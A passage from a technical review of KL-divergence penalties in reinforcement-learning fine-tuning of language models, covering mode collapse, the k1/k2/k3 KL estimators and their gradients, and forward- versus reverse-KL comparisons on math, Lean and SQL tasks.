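When β is small, even a slight advantage in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety. Memorizing one correct answer is also easier for a language model than reproducing the exact mix of all correct answers. Dymetman therefore expects training to drift toward memorizing one answer, but describes this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

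In a toy model, the policy writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and the answer is correct if the first and last match. The policy chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it can't copy the first directly. It starts correct 35% of the time. At β = 0.2, the optimized policy puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone.

As in the bell-curve problem, the direction of the KL matters a great deal here. The best forward-KL match to the filtered reference keeps much more variety but is correct only 39% of the time, so neither outcome is attractive. Dymetman also tried a policy that conditioned on both earlier symbols and could therefore represent the filtered reference exactly. Gradient ascent still collapsed at small β because the early push toward accuracy was so steep, so an inadequate model is not the only cause of collapse.

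Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, a paper that Dymetman co-wrote, drop the penalty and match the filtered reference p directly. Reverse KL can't serve for this, since it is infinite for any policy that is ever wrong. They use α-divergences,

D_α(π, p) = [1 − Σ π(y)^α · p(y)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)]

which approach forward KL as α goes to 0 and reverse KL as α goes to 1. If c is the policy's accuracy, the formula splits into two parts:

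D_α(π, p) = (1 − c^α) / [α(1 − α)] + c^α · D_α(π_correct, p)

The first part penalizes wrong answers. The second compares the policy's mix of correct answers, π_correct, with the desired mix. As α approaches 1, only the first part grows without limit, so accuracy becomes almost all that matters.

Suppose p splits evenly between two correct answers. One policy gives each answer 33% of the time and is otherwise wrong. A second policy gives one answer 80% of the time and the other 10%, so it is more accurate but less balanced. At α = 0, the first policy is closer to p, with a divergence of 0.42 compared with 0.57 for the second. At α = 0.9, the second is closer, with a divergence of 1.33 compared with 3.47 for the first.

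The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They trained it on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@256 is the chance that at least one of 256 attempts does.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
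| GRPO, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Raising α traded coverage for accuracy fairly steadily. It also made the proofs less varied, with the entropy of the lemmas they used falling from 4.1 for the base model to 3.9 at α = 0.25 and 2.5 at α = 0.999. But the test set had only 200 problems, so each problem is worth half a percentage point. The best coverage result beat the base model by four problems and penalized GRPO by three. The loss from unpenalized GRPO was larger, at eleven problems. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model on one kind of task. They also couldn't tell whether α changed the best policy available to the network or only the path that training took toward it.

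### Collapse on the way to the optimum

The path may matter more than either account suggests. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the simplest possible case, where the policy has one adjustable number (a logit) per outcome and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. Write p_i for the probability of outcome i and a_i for its reward minus the current average. Then

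rate of change of ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

Training samples common outcomes more often, so each outcome's update is multiplied by its own probability. When two outcomes are equally good, the more common one is therefore reinforced more and grows faster.

In example A without a penalty, the standard method starts out five times as likely as the unusual one. Under this equation, it becomes 19 times as likely by the time the probability of the wrong answer has fallen from 70% to 10%, and about 60 times as likely when that probability reaches 1%. Reaching the optimum doesn't require this change, because every policy that is always correct is equally good under this objective.

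Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling the collapse inevitable whatever the optimization algorithm. Natural gradient ascent corrects for how sensitive the probabilities are to each logit, which removes the multiplication, so equally rewarded outcomes keep their odds. The equation also leaves out any KL penalty. With a penalty, equally rewarded outcomes have the same odds at the optimum as in the reference policy. The penalty pulls the policy back toward those odds, though the pull may be too weak to notice when β is small. The paper's milder claim that KL penalties oppose the collapse without removing its source is easier to defend.

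Their fix, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. This cancels the extra factor, so the policy converges to giving each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. In practice, the method estimates an outcome's probability from how often it appears in a group of sampled responses. They tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid solutions, and measured what share of those solutions the trained model could find. All the methods included a KL penalty toward the pretrained model.

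| Puzzle type | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than those MARA achieved outside the 1-or-2 task, but they come from puzzles where it is easy to tell whether two solutions are the same. In open-ended writing, nearly every response in a group is unique, so dividing by frequency would scale all the rewards equally and change nothing. Sampling in proportion to reward can also be a poor goal. With one excellent answer that has a reward of 1 and a hundred weak ones that have a reward of 0.1 each, the policy would give the excellent answer only 9% of the time.

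The paper also reports big gains in molecule design, where its method found 1,478 good molecules on the harder task and REINVENT found 1. But in GX-Chen's experiments, REINVENT found its first hundred molecules on a task with the same name after about 1,400 evaluations. The two setups must differ, and part of the gain may come from a weak baseline.

Penalties have also failed to prevent collapse in longer runs. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models on reasoning problems with GRPO. Accuracy eventually fell sharply whether they used a KL penalty, a Jensen–Shannon penalty or neither. They prove that under either penalty, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best reasoning strategy once that strategy's reward lead is large enough relative to β. This is close to GX-Chen's argument about unequal rewards, applied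 to strategies instead of single responses. It doesn't cover strategies with exactly equal rewards.

### Which explanations conflict

Much of the disagreement is about what a diverse policy should look like. In example A, the objectives have these optima, with β = 0.1 where there is a penalty:

| Objective | Wrong | Correct, standard | Correct, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-KL penalty | 0.01% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
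| Forward-KL penalty | 6.8% | 77.7% | 15.5% |
| Match to the filtered reference | 0 | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| MARA with reverse KL | 0.01% | 50% | 50% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The reverse-KL penalty and the filtered match have almost the same optimum. Kruszewski and colleagues regard that optimum as preserving diversity, because it keeps the reference's variety among correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues regard it as a failure when the reference strongly favors some of those answers over others. Which view is right depends on the application. The reference's probabilities may be good enough for someone searching for a proof, given enough attempts, but someone designing molecules also wants the rare candidates.

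The two papers do disagree about why diversity is lost. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss to the divergence and the network's limits, not to the target, while GX-Chen and colleagues say that the target is enough to explain it. Neither explanation fully accounts for the 1-or-2 task. The network's limits can't be the cause there, because MARA produced an even split, which shows that the network could represent one. The target can't be the whole cause either, because with equal rewards it keeps the original model's odds, yet a few runs collapsed onto 2, the answer that the original model favored less. Something in the training process must have amplified small differences, as Sinha's equation would predict, perhaps with help from random sampling. When rewards differ and β is small, however, GX-Chen's explanation is sufficient without training dynamics, because the optimum already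 has one peak.

The Lean results are the best evidence here on whether the reverse-KL penalty itself causes the loss of diversity, and they suggest that it doesn't. The GRPO run that lost eleven problems had no KL penalty. Adding one, which the paper defines as reverse KL, brought coverage back to slightly above the base model's level but erased about nine of the fifteen points gained in single-attempt accuracy.

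## Is the divergence in the formula the one that training optimizes?

Kruszewski and colleagues define the penalty in their Lean experiment as reverse KL, but the run may have applied a different one. Training software estimates the KL from samples, and GRPO's usual method trains the policy to lower forward KL instead. If their run used that method, its result is weaker evidence about reverse KL than it appears.

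### Three ways to estimate KL

Calculating the KL exactly requires the probability of every possible response under both policies. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, has 10⁵⁰ possible responses of ten tokens. Training software therefore estimates the KL by sampling some responses from the policy, calculating a number for each, and averaging the results.

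Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three such numbers. Write ρ for π_ref(y)/π(y), the inverse of the density ratio. Then:

k1 = −ln ρ

k2 = ½(ln ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

The average of k1 is the reverse KL by definition, but individual values vary widely and can be negative, which a KL never is. k3 adds ρ − 1 to k1. This term averages to zero over the policy's own responses, so the average of k3 is also the reverse KL. Because ln ρ never exceeds ρ − 1, k3 is never negative. k2 is never negative either, but its average is not the reverse KL.

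In the earlier two-response example, the reference gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, and the trained policy splits evenly:

| Sampled response | ρ | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | −0.588 | 0.173 | 0.212 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.609 | 1.295 | 0.809 |
| Average | | 0.511 | 0.734 | 0.511 |

The true reverse KL is 0.511, so k1 and k3 are right on average and k2 is too high.

Schulman measured the noise using two bell curves with a KL of 0.005. The standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true KL, compared with 1.4 times for k2 and k3. The bias of k2 was 0.2% in that test but 25% when the KL was 0.5. k3 therefore looks like the best choice for measuring KL, and GRPO uses it. But training also needs the gradient of the KL, which is how the KL changes as the network's parameters change, and a good estimate of the KL doesn't necessarily give a good estimate of its gradient.

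### What happens when training differentiates the estimate

Training software adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the loss. GRPO adds β·k3 to the loss, and the software works out how k3 would change for each sampled response. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain that this leaves out part of the gradient, because changing the parameters also changes how often the policy produces each response. For any number k calculated from a response,

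∇ Σ π·k = Σ π·∇k + Σ π·k·∇ln π

where ∇ is the gradient. The first sum covers changes in k and the second covers changes in the sampling. Differentiating k as a loss gives only the first sum.

For k1, the reference is fixed, so ∇k1 = ∇ln π. The first sum is Σ π·∇ln π = Σ ∇π, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Adding k1 to the loss therefore contributes a gradient that is zero on average. The whole reverse-KL gradient is in the second sum, Σ π·ln(π/π_ref)·∇ln π.

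For k2, the chain rule gives ∇k2 = ln(π/π_ref)·∇ln π. The average of this gradient over samples from π is exactly the reverse-KL gradient, even though the average of k2 itself is not the reverse KL.

The gradient of k3 is (1 − ρ)·∇ln π. Over samples from π, the ∇ln π term averages to zero. Since π·ρ = π_ref, the remaining term averages to −Σ π_ref·∇ln π, which is the gradient of forward KL.

The two-response example confirms this. Let the adjustable parameter be the log-odds of B. At an even split, raising it increases ln π(B) at a rate of 0.5 and decreases ln π(A) at the same rate. The average gradients are:

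k1: 0.5(1)(0.5) + 0.5(1)(−0.5) = 0

k2: 0.5(1.609)(0.5) + 0.5(−0.588)(−0.5) = 0.549

k3: 0.5(0.8)(0.5) + 0.5(−0.8)(−0.5) = 0.400

Differentiating the exact formulas gives 0.549 for reverse KL and 0.400 for forward KL.

The penalty from k3 comes entirely from the ρ − 1 term that Schulman added to reduce noise. Tang and Munos point out that scaling this term by any constant leaves the mean of the estimate unchanged but scales the penalty's gradient by the same constant.

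A run labelled "reverse KL" can therefore have the forward-KL target. In a simulation with 100 possible responses, Tang and Munos found that training with k3 in the loss approached the forward-KL target, not the reverse-KL one. (They use "reverse KL" for what this report calls forward KL.) In example A at β = 0.1, reaching the forward-KL target would leave the wrong answer with a probability of 6.8% instead of 0.01%.

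For longer responses, the software sums k3 over the tokens. This penalizes the forward KL between the two policies' next-token probabilities, but only at points that the trained policy reaches. If a chatbot no longer begins its geometry answers with a diagram, the penalty covers that change but barely covers changes in what the chatbot would write after a diagram. A forward KL over whole responses would include both, because it averages over the reference policy's responses. Tang and Munos conclude that k3 in the loss doesn't give the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

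### Putting the estimate in the reward

The older method, which Stiennon and colleagues used, subtracts β·k1 from the reward. Reinforcement learning multiplies each response's reward by ∇ln π, which produces the second sum in the formula above. The first sum is zero for k1, so the second sum is the whole gradient and the penalty is reverse KL. Summing k1 over the whole response also accounts for early tokens that lead to large differences later, which a separate k2 loss for each token would miss.

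With k3 in the reward, the average gradient is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. In the two-response example this is 0.549 − 0.400 = 0.149, about a quarter of the intended strength. The average gradient can also have the wrong sign. If the policy gives B 1% of the time, the reverse-KL gradient is −0.024 and the forward-KL gradient is −0.090, so the difference is +0.066. The penalty then makes B even rarer, which moves the policy further from the reference.

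### Testing the four placements

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 math problems with automatically checked answers, using fresh samples for each update and values of β from 0.05 to 1. They then tested the models on other math problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

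| Placement | What the average gradient penalizes | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 in loss | Nothing | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, the runs that stayed stable performed about as well as runs without a penalty, as expected from the mathematics. Shah and colleagues suggest that noise made the other runs unstable, since a gradient that averages to zero still varies from sample to sample. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports similar instability in models that don't write strictly from left to right. With k1 in the loss, the estimated KL fell far below zero and the gradients grew out of control. Training was also unstable with k3 but remained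 stable with k2.

Between the two stable placements, k1 in the reward gave better results than k3 in the loss on every task. At β = 0.05, the average relative improvements were:

| Model | Math | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

So the large advantage outside the training domain appeared in only one of the two models. In another test with Qwen, Shah's team put k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the complete reverse-KL gradient. This also beat k3 in the loss alone, which suggests that the problem was the incomplete gradient, not k3 itself.

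These comparisons use the same β for both methods, but the same β can restrain the model more under one divergence than the other. Performance fell as β rose under both methods, so k3 in the loss may have done worse partly because it restrained the model more. Tang and Munos instead compared the reward each method achieved at a given KL from the reference. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and β = 0.001, they found little difference between k3 in the loss and the correct reverse-KL gradient. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the two KLs to be nearly equal.

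The methods differed clearly when the policies were far apart. Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the reverse KL between them. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, while using k3 in the loss barely reduced it. Gradients that accounted for a token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster still.

Shah and colleagues also tested training on responses from an older copy of the policy, a common way to save time in large runs. None of the four placements gives an unbiased gradient for whole responses in that setting. Even so, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilized runs that were unstable without a penalty.

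All of Shah's experiments used rewards based on correct answers, so they don't show which placement best limits exploitation of a flawed reward model. A KL penalty didn't always help, since training without one did best on a code-reasoning task with fresh samples.

### Which recipes still use a KL term

Several published methods for training models to reason have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied variant of GRPO, removes it because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning may need to move far from its starting point. DAPO also rewards correct final answers instead of using a reward model, which removes one of the main reasons for staying close to the reference. *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in removing the penalty, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default algorithm. *DeepTool* (2026), which studies models that use tools while reasoning,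 includes a KL penalty with k3 in its training formula but lists β as 0.0 in its settings, so the penalty had no effect.

Removing the penalty can hurt performance outside the training task. *APO* (2025), which studied models that handle both images and text, found that removing it improved performance on a visual math benchmark at most points in training. But the model with the penalty consistently did better on general benchmarks. The paper's method therefore keeps the penalty and adjusts its weight according to the difficulty of each problem.

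Other projects keep a KL term mainly for stability. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that when the reward came only at the end of a task, GRPO's error rose during training without the KL term. But that term measured distance from the recent policy that generated the samples, so the result is stronger evidence for limiting each update than for staying near a fixed reference.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, keeps k3 in the loss but multiplies it by π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that generated the sample. This correction accounts for updates made since then and supplies the missing part of the gradient. The product's average over samples from π_old is Σ π·k3, so the software differentiates π as well as k3. This holds even for a fresh sample, where the ratio equals 1, because the ratio's gradient is ∇ln π, not zero. Shah and colleagues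 credit *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) with the idea, and note that it corrects the gradient for each token, not for the whole response.

The DeepSeek team was mainly concerned about tokens that the policy chooses much less often than the reference does. Suppose the reference chooses a token 50% of the time and the policy chooses it 0.1% of the time, so ρ = 500. When the policy does sample that token, the original k3 loss pushes its probability up with a weight of 499. With the correction and a fresh sample, the terms containing ρ cancel, leaving a weight of ln ρ, or about 6.2. The team says that the large weights made training noisy and unstable. But it used the correction with three other stabilizing measures, so the final model's performance doesn't show how much the correction helped. The team also found that a weak penalty, or none,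 could work better in some domains, such as mathematics.

*What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports that nearly every GRPO implementation still uses the uncorrected version. It recommends putting k1 in the reward until software libraries adopt the correction, and reporting both the estimator and its placement with every result.

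## What happens when models are trained with forward and reverse KL?

Forward KL penalties worked better than reverse KL penalties in two of the four main comparisons, and worse in the other two. Most of these comparisons also changed something besides the direction of the penalty.

### Forward KL as rehearsal

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for forward KL. Its method, DPH-RL, first gives the original model eight attempts at every training prompt. A prompt counts as mastered if Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solves it at least six times, or at least seven times for Qwen models. DPH-RL then stores a correct answer from the original model for each mastered prompt.

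During training, the other prompts earn a reward and have no penalty. Mastered prompts earn no reward, and their only loss is the divergence from the original model, calculated on the stored answers. For forward KL, the loss on a stored answer y is

ln π_ref(y) − ln π(y)

The first term is fixed, so training just makes y more likely. The model learns to imitate its own earlier correct answers. Li and colleagues compare this to experience replay, in which a model keeps training on old data. Using stored answers also avoids the gradient problem from the previous section, because the chance of drawing each one doesn't change as the policy changes.

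The team also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL from each policy to the midpoint between them, and α-divergences, which range from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1. Kruszewski and colleagues number α the opposite way.

In the main experiment, Llama was trained to write SQL database queries. The training data came only from Bird, a set of questions about databases, and the tests covered Bird, a second SQL benchmark called Spider, and six sets of math problems. In the table, "greedy" means a single answer generated by always choosing the most likely token. The math column averages pass@k over the six math sets, with k between 8 and 64.

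| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 | Math, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no KL | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no KL | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL, all prompts | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| α = 0.2, mastered prompts | 60.1 | 69.1 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| α = 0.5, mastered prompts | 60.8 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 82.5 | 56.6 |
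| α = 0.8, mastered prompts | 60.5 | 70.4 | 75.8 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Forward KL, mastered prompts | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon, mastered prompts | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL performed almost equally well. The closest comparison for the reverse-KL run is DAPO, which used the same settings, and adding the penalty raised pass@16 from 69.0 to 71.8. The KL penalty in the Lean experiment also raised coverage. These results don't fit the paper's claim that reverse KL speeds up the loss of diversity, at least on the task the model was trained on.

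The forward-KL model did better on the other tests. It led by five points on Spider and by more than twelve in math, where the reverse-KL model did worse than models with no penalty. The original model still had the best pass@16 on both SQL benchmarks, so DPH-RL reduced the loss of coverage without eliminating it.

The team trained each SQL model three times and kept the run with the highest pass@16 on Bird, so small differences on Bird are hard to interpret. But the ranking was clearer with up to 256 attempts per question. GRPO and DAPO leveled off at about 75%, reverse KL did better than GRPO, and the DPH-RL models did better still.

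Li and colleagues also tested whether the trained models could still solve the problems that the original model had solved within eight attempts. Models trained with reverse KL or no penalty could solve only about 85% of them. Reverse KL retained more than GRPO on Bird, but about the same on Spider.

In another test, they built a model that wrote SQL in five styles and sampled 32 answers to each question. After training with a reverse-KL penalty, most answers used a single style, while forward KL preserved several. If the styles were equally accurate, the training process would have to be the cause of the collapse, because the target distribution under either penalty keeps equally rewarded answers in the same proportions as the reference model. Training on stored answers may counteract the collapse by continually reintroducing the other styles.

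The math experiments used automatically checked answers and seven test sets:

| Training | Llama, average accuracy | Llama, pass@k | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 55.1 | 65.4 |
| GRPO, no KL | 20.9 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| Reverse KL | 20.1 | 49.6 | 68.0 |
| Forward KL, mastered prompts | 21.3 | 54.4 | 70.4 |
| Jensen–Shannon, mastered prompts | 22.1 | 54.2 | 70.7 |

For Llama, DPH-RL mostly prevented a loss of coverage. For Qwen, every method improved coverage, and DPH-RL improved it most. But some of the test sets are small. With Qwen, forward KL led reverse KL by two problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition exam with 30 problems.

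### Does the direction explain the improvement?

DPH-RL changed three things about the reverse-KL baseline besides the direction of the divergence. The baseline applied the KL penalty to every prompt, measured the divergence on answers from the model being trained, and kept rewarding the model on prompts it had already mastered.

The baseline may not have used a reverse-KL gradient. According to the paper, the baseline followed the standard GRPO implementation, which normally puts the k3 estimator in the loss. If this run did so, it penalized forward KL one token at a time, and the experiment compared two ways of applying forward KL.

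No run applied reverse KL to the mastered prompts alone. The α-divergence runs come closest, since they all used mastered prompts and varied only the divergence. At α = 0.2, where the divergence is close to reverse KL, the math score was 57.9, compared with 48.5 for the baseline. This gain is about three quarters of the gain from the baseline to forward KL, so most of the benefit in math probably came from changes other than the switch to forward KL.

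On Spider, by contrast, the direction of the divergence seems to have mattered. Pass@16 was 80.1 at α = 0.2, slightly below the baseline's 80.6, and rose steadily to 85.7 as the divergence moved toward forward KL.

Even this series isn't perfectly controlled. By the paper's formula, the α-divergence loss on a stored answer is lowest when the answer is as likely as it was under the original model, whereas the forward-KL loss keeps falling as the answer becomes more likely. Part of the advantage at the forward-KL end could therefore come from extra imitation of correct answers.

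Another set of runs kept the Jensen–Shannon divergence and changed how many prompts it covered:

| Prompts with the penalty | Number of prompts | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved 8 times out of 8 | 692 | 61.4 | 73.5 | 87.2 |
| At least 7 out of 8 | 1,529 | 61.3 | 73.6 | 87.2 |
| At least 6 out of 8 | 2,248 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 |
| At least 5 out of 8 | 3,175 | 60.2 | 74.0 | 88.9 |
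| All | 8,958 | 57.4 | 76.6 | 90.3 |

Penalizing every prompt gave the best coverage, even beating the original model on Bird, but lowered greedy accuracy below GRPO's 58.5. So limiting the penalty to mastered prompts mainly protects accuracy. It can't explain why DPH-RL had better coverage than the baseline, which also penalized every prompt. The stored correct answers are a more likely reason, but Li and colleagues didn't test their effect separately. That would require calculating a reverse-KL penalty on the same stored answers.

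The penalty weights also complicate the comparison between forward KL and Jensen–Shannon. The main runs used a weight of 0.01 for forward KL and 0.2 for Jensen–Shannon. For small changes in the policy, Jensen–Shannon is only a quarter as large as either KL, so its penalty was still about five times as strong. A Jensen–Shannon run with a weight of 0.05, which is closer to equal strength, reached a pass@16 of 70.9 on Bird and 83.8 on Spider. Both scores are slightly below forward KL's, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer Jensen–Shannon for coverage.

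### Experiments that favor reverse KL

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, got better results from reverse KL. GRPO gives every token in a response the same score. Their method, FRPO, then subtracts

β × the sum of ln(π/π_ref) from the current token to the end

The penalty on an early token therefore includes the differences it leads to later, which a separate penalty on each token would miss. When Yao and colleagues subtracted the KL from the reward before GRPO's normalization, training collapsed for all three models they tried, although Shah and colleagues had found that k1 in the reward was stable. Yao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the normalization, which mixes the penalty into the group's average and spread and then gives every token the same combined score.

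The paper compared forward and reverse KL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base after training on about 12,000 math problems. The table averages the paper's pass@16 results over six test sets.

| Training | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.2 |
| GRPO, no KL | 49.5 |
| Forward KL, k3 | 47.8 |
| Forward KL, k3 with baseline | 46.4 |
| Reverse KL, k3 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL, k3 with baseline | 47.9 |
| Reverse KL, k1 (standard FRPO) | 52.2 |

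Reverse KL was 4.6 points ahead with plain k3, and forward KL did worse than no penalty. The textbook description would have predicted the opposite, because pass@16 rewards coverage, which forward KL is supposed to protect. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept the model's answers more random than is useful in math.

But reverse KL's lead depends on how the penalty is calculated. k3 is never negative, so its sum over later tokens always counts against a response. The "baseline" runs subtract a typical value to correct for this. With that correction, reverse KL's lead fell to 1.5 points, and the reverse-KL model's score on the MATH500 test set dropped from 84.8% to 68.3%, slightly below the untrained model's. Reverse KL also didn't lead on every test. On the 2025 AIME, plain forward k3 scored 18.9% and plain reverse k3 11.8%.

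The paper's plots also show a gap between k1 and k3, especially under forward KL, and Yao and colleagues chose k1 as the default. Their forward-KL version of k1 is hard to interpret because they describe the forward estimators as the reverse ones with the ratio inverted, which makes k1 equal to ln(π_ref/π). Averaged over the trained policy's answers, this is the negative of the reverse KL, so if the experiment used that definition, its "penalty" rewarded the model for moving away from the reference.

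The other result in favor of reverse KL comes from *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*. Its Dual-PPO method has two reverse-KL penalties, one for distance from the initial model and one for distance from the recent policy that generated the samples. The second has 70% of the total weight. A variant, Dual-Mix-PPO, changes only the second penalty to forward KL. The experiment trained Qwen2-7B to give helpful answers, with a larger Qwen model scoring them, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

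Dual-Mix-PPO had steadier training curves but ended with a lower reward. The paper concludes that forward KL made the policy too cautious. But both versions used reverse KL to penalize drift from the initial model, so the experiment compares ways to limit each update, not ways to keep a model near its starting point. The same model also scored the answers in both training and evaluation, so a higher score could partly reflect reward hacking.

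The forward penalty may also contain an error. The paper subtracts (π_t/π)·ln(π_t/π) from the reward, where π_t is the recent policy. PPO normally treats the reward as a fixed number and doesn't differentiate it. If it did so here, the penalty would lower the score of answers that have become rarer than under π_t, making them rarer still. In the earlier two-response example, using the reference as π_t, the average gradient would be −0.345, while the correct forward-KL gradient is 0.400. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against forward KL.

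### Looking for answers outside the reference

Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, focused more on finding new answers than on keeping old ones. They argue that reverse KL restricts the model to answers that the reference model gave a nonzero probability, while forward KL allows others.

The RAPO method combines forward KL with an entropy bonus. The bonus makes the target distribution give some probability to every answer the reference never gives, and that probability grows exponentially with the answer's reward. With forward KL alone, the target gives such an answer some probability only if its reward is higher than that of any answer the reference does give.

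RAPO also adjusts the reference by raising its probabilities to a power between 0 and 1 and rescaling them to add up to 1. A power near 1 leaves the reference almost unchanged, and a power near 0 makes it almost uniform. Answers with low rewards get a lower power, so the penalty pulls the model less strongly toward the original reference where its answers scored poorly. This rule is a heuristic. The published algorithm also replaces the reference with the current policy after each outer round of training.

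Deng and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on 8,000 math problems and tested them on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. RAPO-light is the version without the adjusted reference. The table gives pass@1024, and "hard" refers to problems on which the original model scored zero.

| Model and test | Original | Reverse KL | RAPO-light | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 2024, all | 64.6% | 65.6% | 66.1% | 63.0% |
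| 3B, 2024, hard | 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 3B, 2025, all | 60.0% | 64.6% | 70.6% | 65.3% |
| 3B, 2025, hard | 0 | 17.5% | 30.0% | 24.9% |
| 7B, 2024, all | 77.7% | 74.4% | 68.8% | 80.9% |
| 7B, 2024, hard | 0 | 25.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| 7B, 2025, all | 64.6% | 65.7% | 80.0% | 71.4% |
| 7B, 2025, hard | 0 | 16.6% | 22.0% | 47.9% |

RAPO-light comes closest to changing only the KL direction, though its objective also includes the entropy bonus. It beat reverse KL on both 2025 tests. On the 2024 test, it roughly tied with reverse KL for the 3B model and did worse for the 7B model. The adjusted reference helped the 7B model on hard problems but made the 3B model slightly worse overall. Each exam has 30 problems, so many of these differences amount to one or two problems.

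The reverse-KL models also solved some problems that the original models never solved, so reverse KL didn't completely limit them to what the original models could do. Language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero. At β = 0.04, a common setting, the reverse-KL target multiplies the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by e²⁵, or about 72 billion. A rare correct answer can therefore become common under the target, but the model has to sample it during training first. Forward KL doesn't ensure this by itself, because it can allow an answer that the model still never produces.

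### Fixed preference data

Researchers compared divergences on human preferences before they compared them on math and SQL. In 2023, Wang and colleagues introduced f-DPO, which replaces the reverse KL in DPO with other f-divergences. A later method, f-PO, also extended preference optimization to f-divergences. Li and colleagues point out that both methods learn from existing preference data, while DPH-RL generates new answers during training and checks whether they are correct.

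In f-DPO, the direction changes how the model learns from a comparison. DPO trains the model to widen a gap between the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. Starting from the reference, this is what two simple changes add to that gap:

| Change | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response becomes twice as likely | 0.69β | 0.5β |
| Rejected response becomes half as likely | 0.69β | β |

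In f-DPO with forward KL, making the preferred response more likely can add at most β to the reward margin, while making the rejected response less likely can add to it without limit. The forward-KL version therefore depends more on suppressing bad responses. This effect doesn't involve practicing old answers, so DPH-RL's results don't carry over to f-DPO.

### Forgetting

The direction of KL matters differently for how training on one task affects performance on others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL predicted forgetting, but they measured forward KL without using it as a penalty.

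They also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than imitation when both reached the same performance on the new task. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning makes the model's own successful answers more likely, which tends to lead to a solution near the original policy. Imitation pulls the model toward the answers in the training data, even if the model could already get the same result another way.

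Example A, which has one wrong answer and two correct methods, shows the size of this effect. Suppose two kinds of training both reduce wrong answers from 70% to 1%. Reinforcement learning that keeps the odds between the correct methods unchanged ends with a forward KL of 2.62. Imitating a textbook that always uses the unusual method, until the standard method also falls to 1%, ends with 3.63. Reinforcement learning without a penalty favors the more common method, as Sinha's equation predicts, but even at odds of 60 to 1 for that method, the forward KL is only 2.69.

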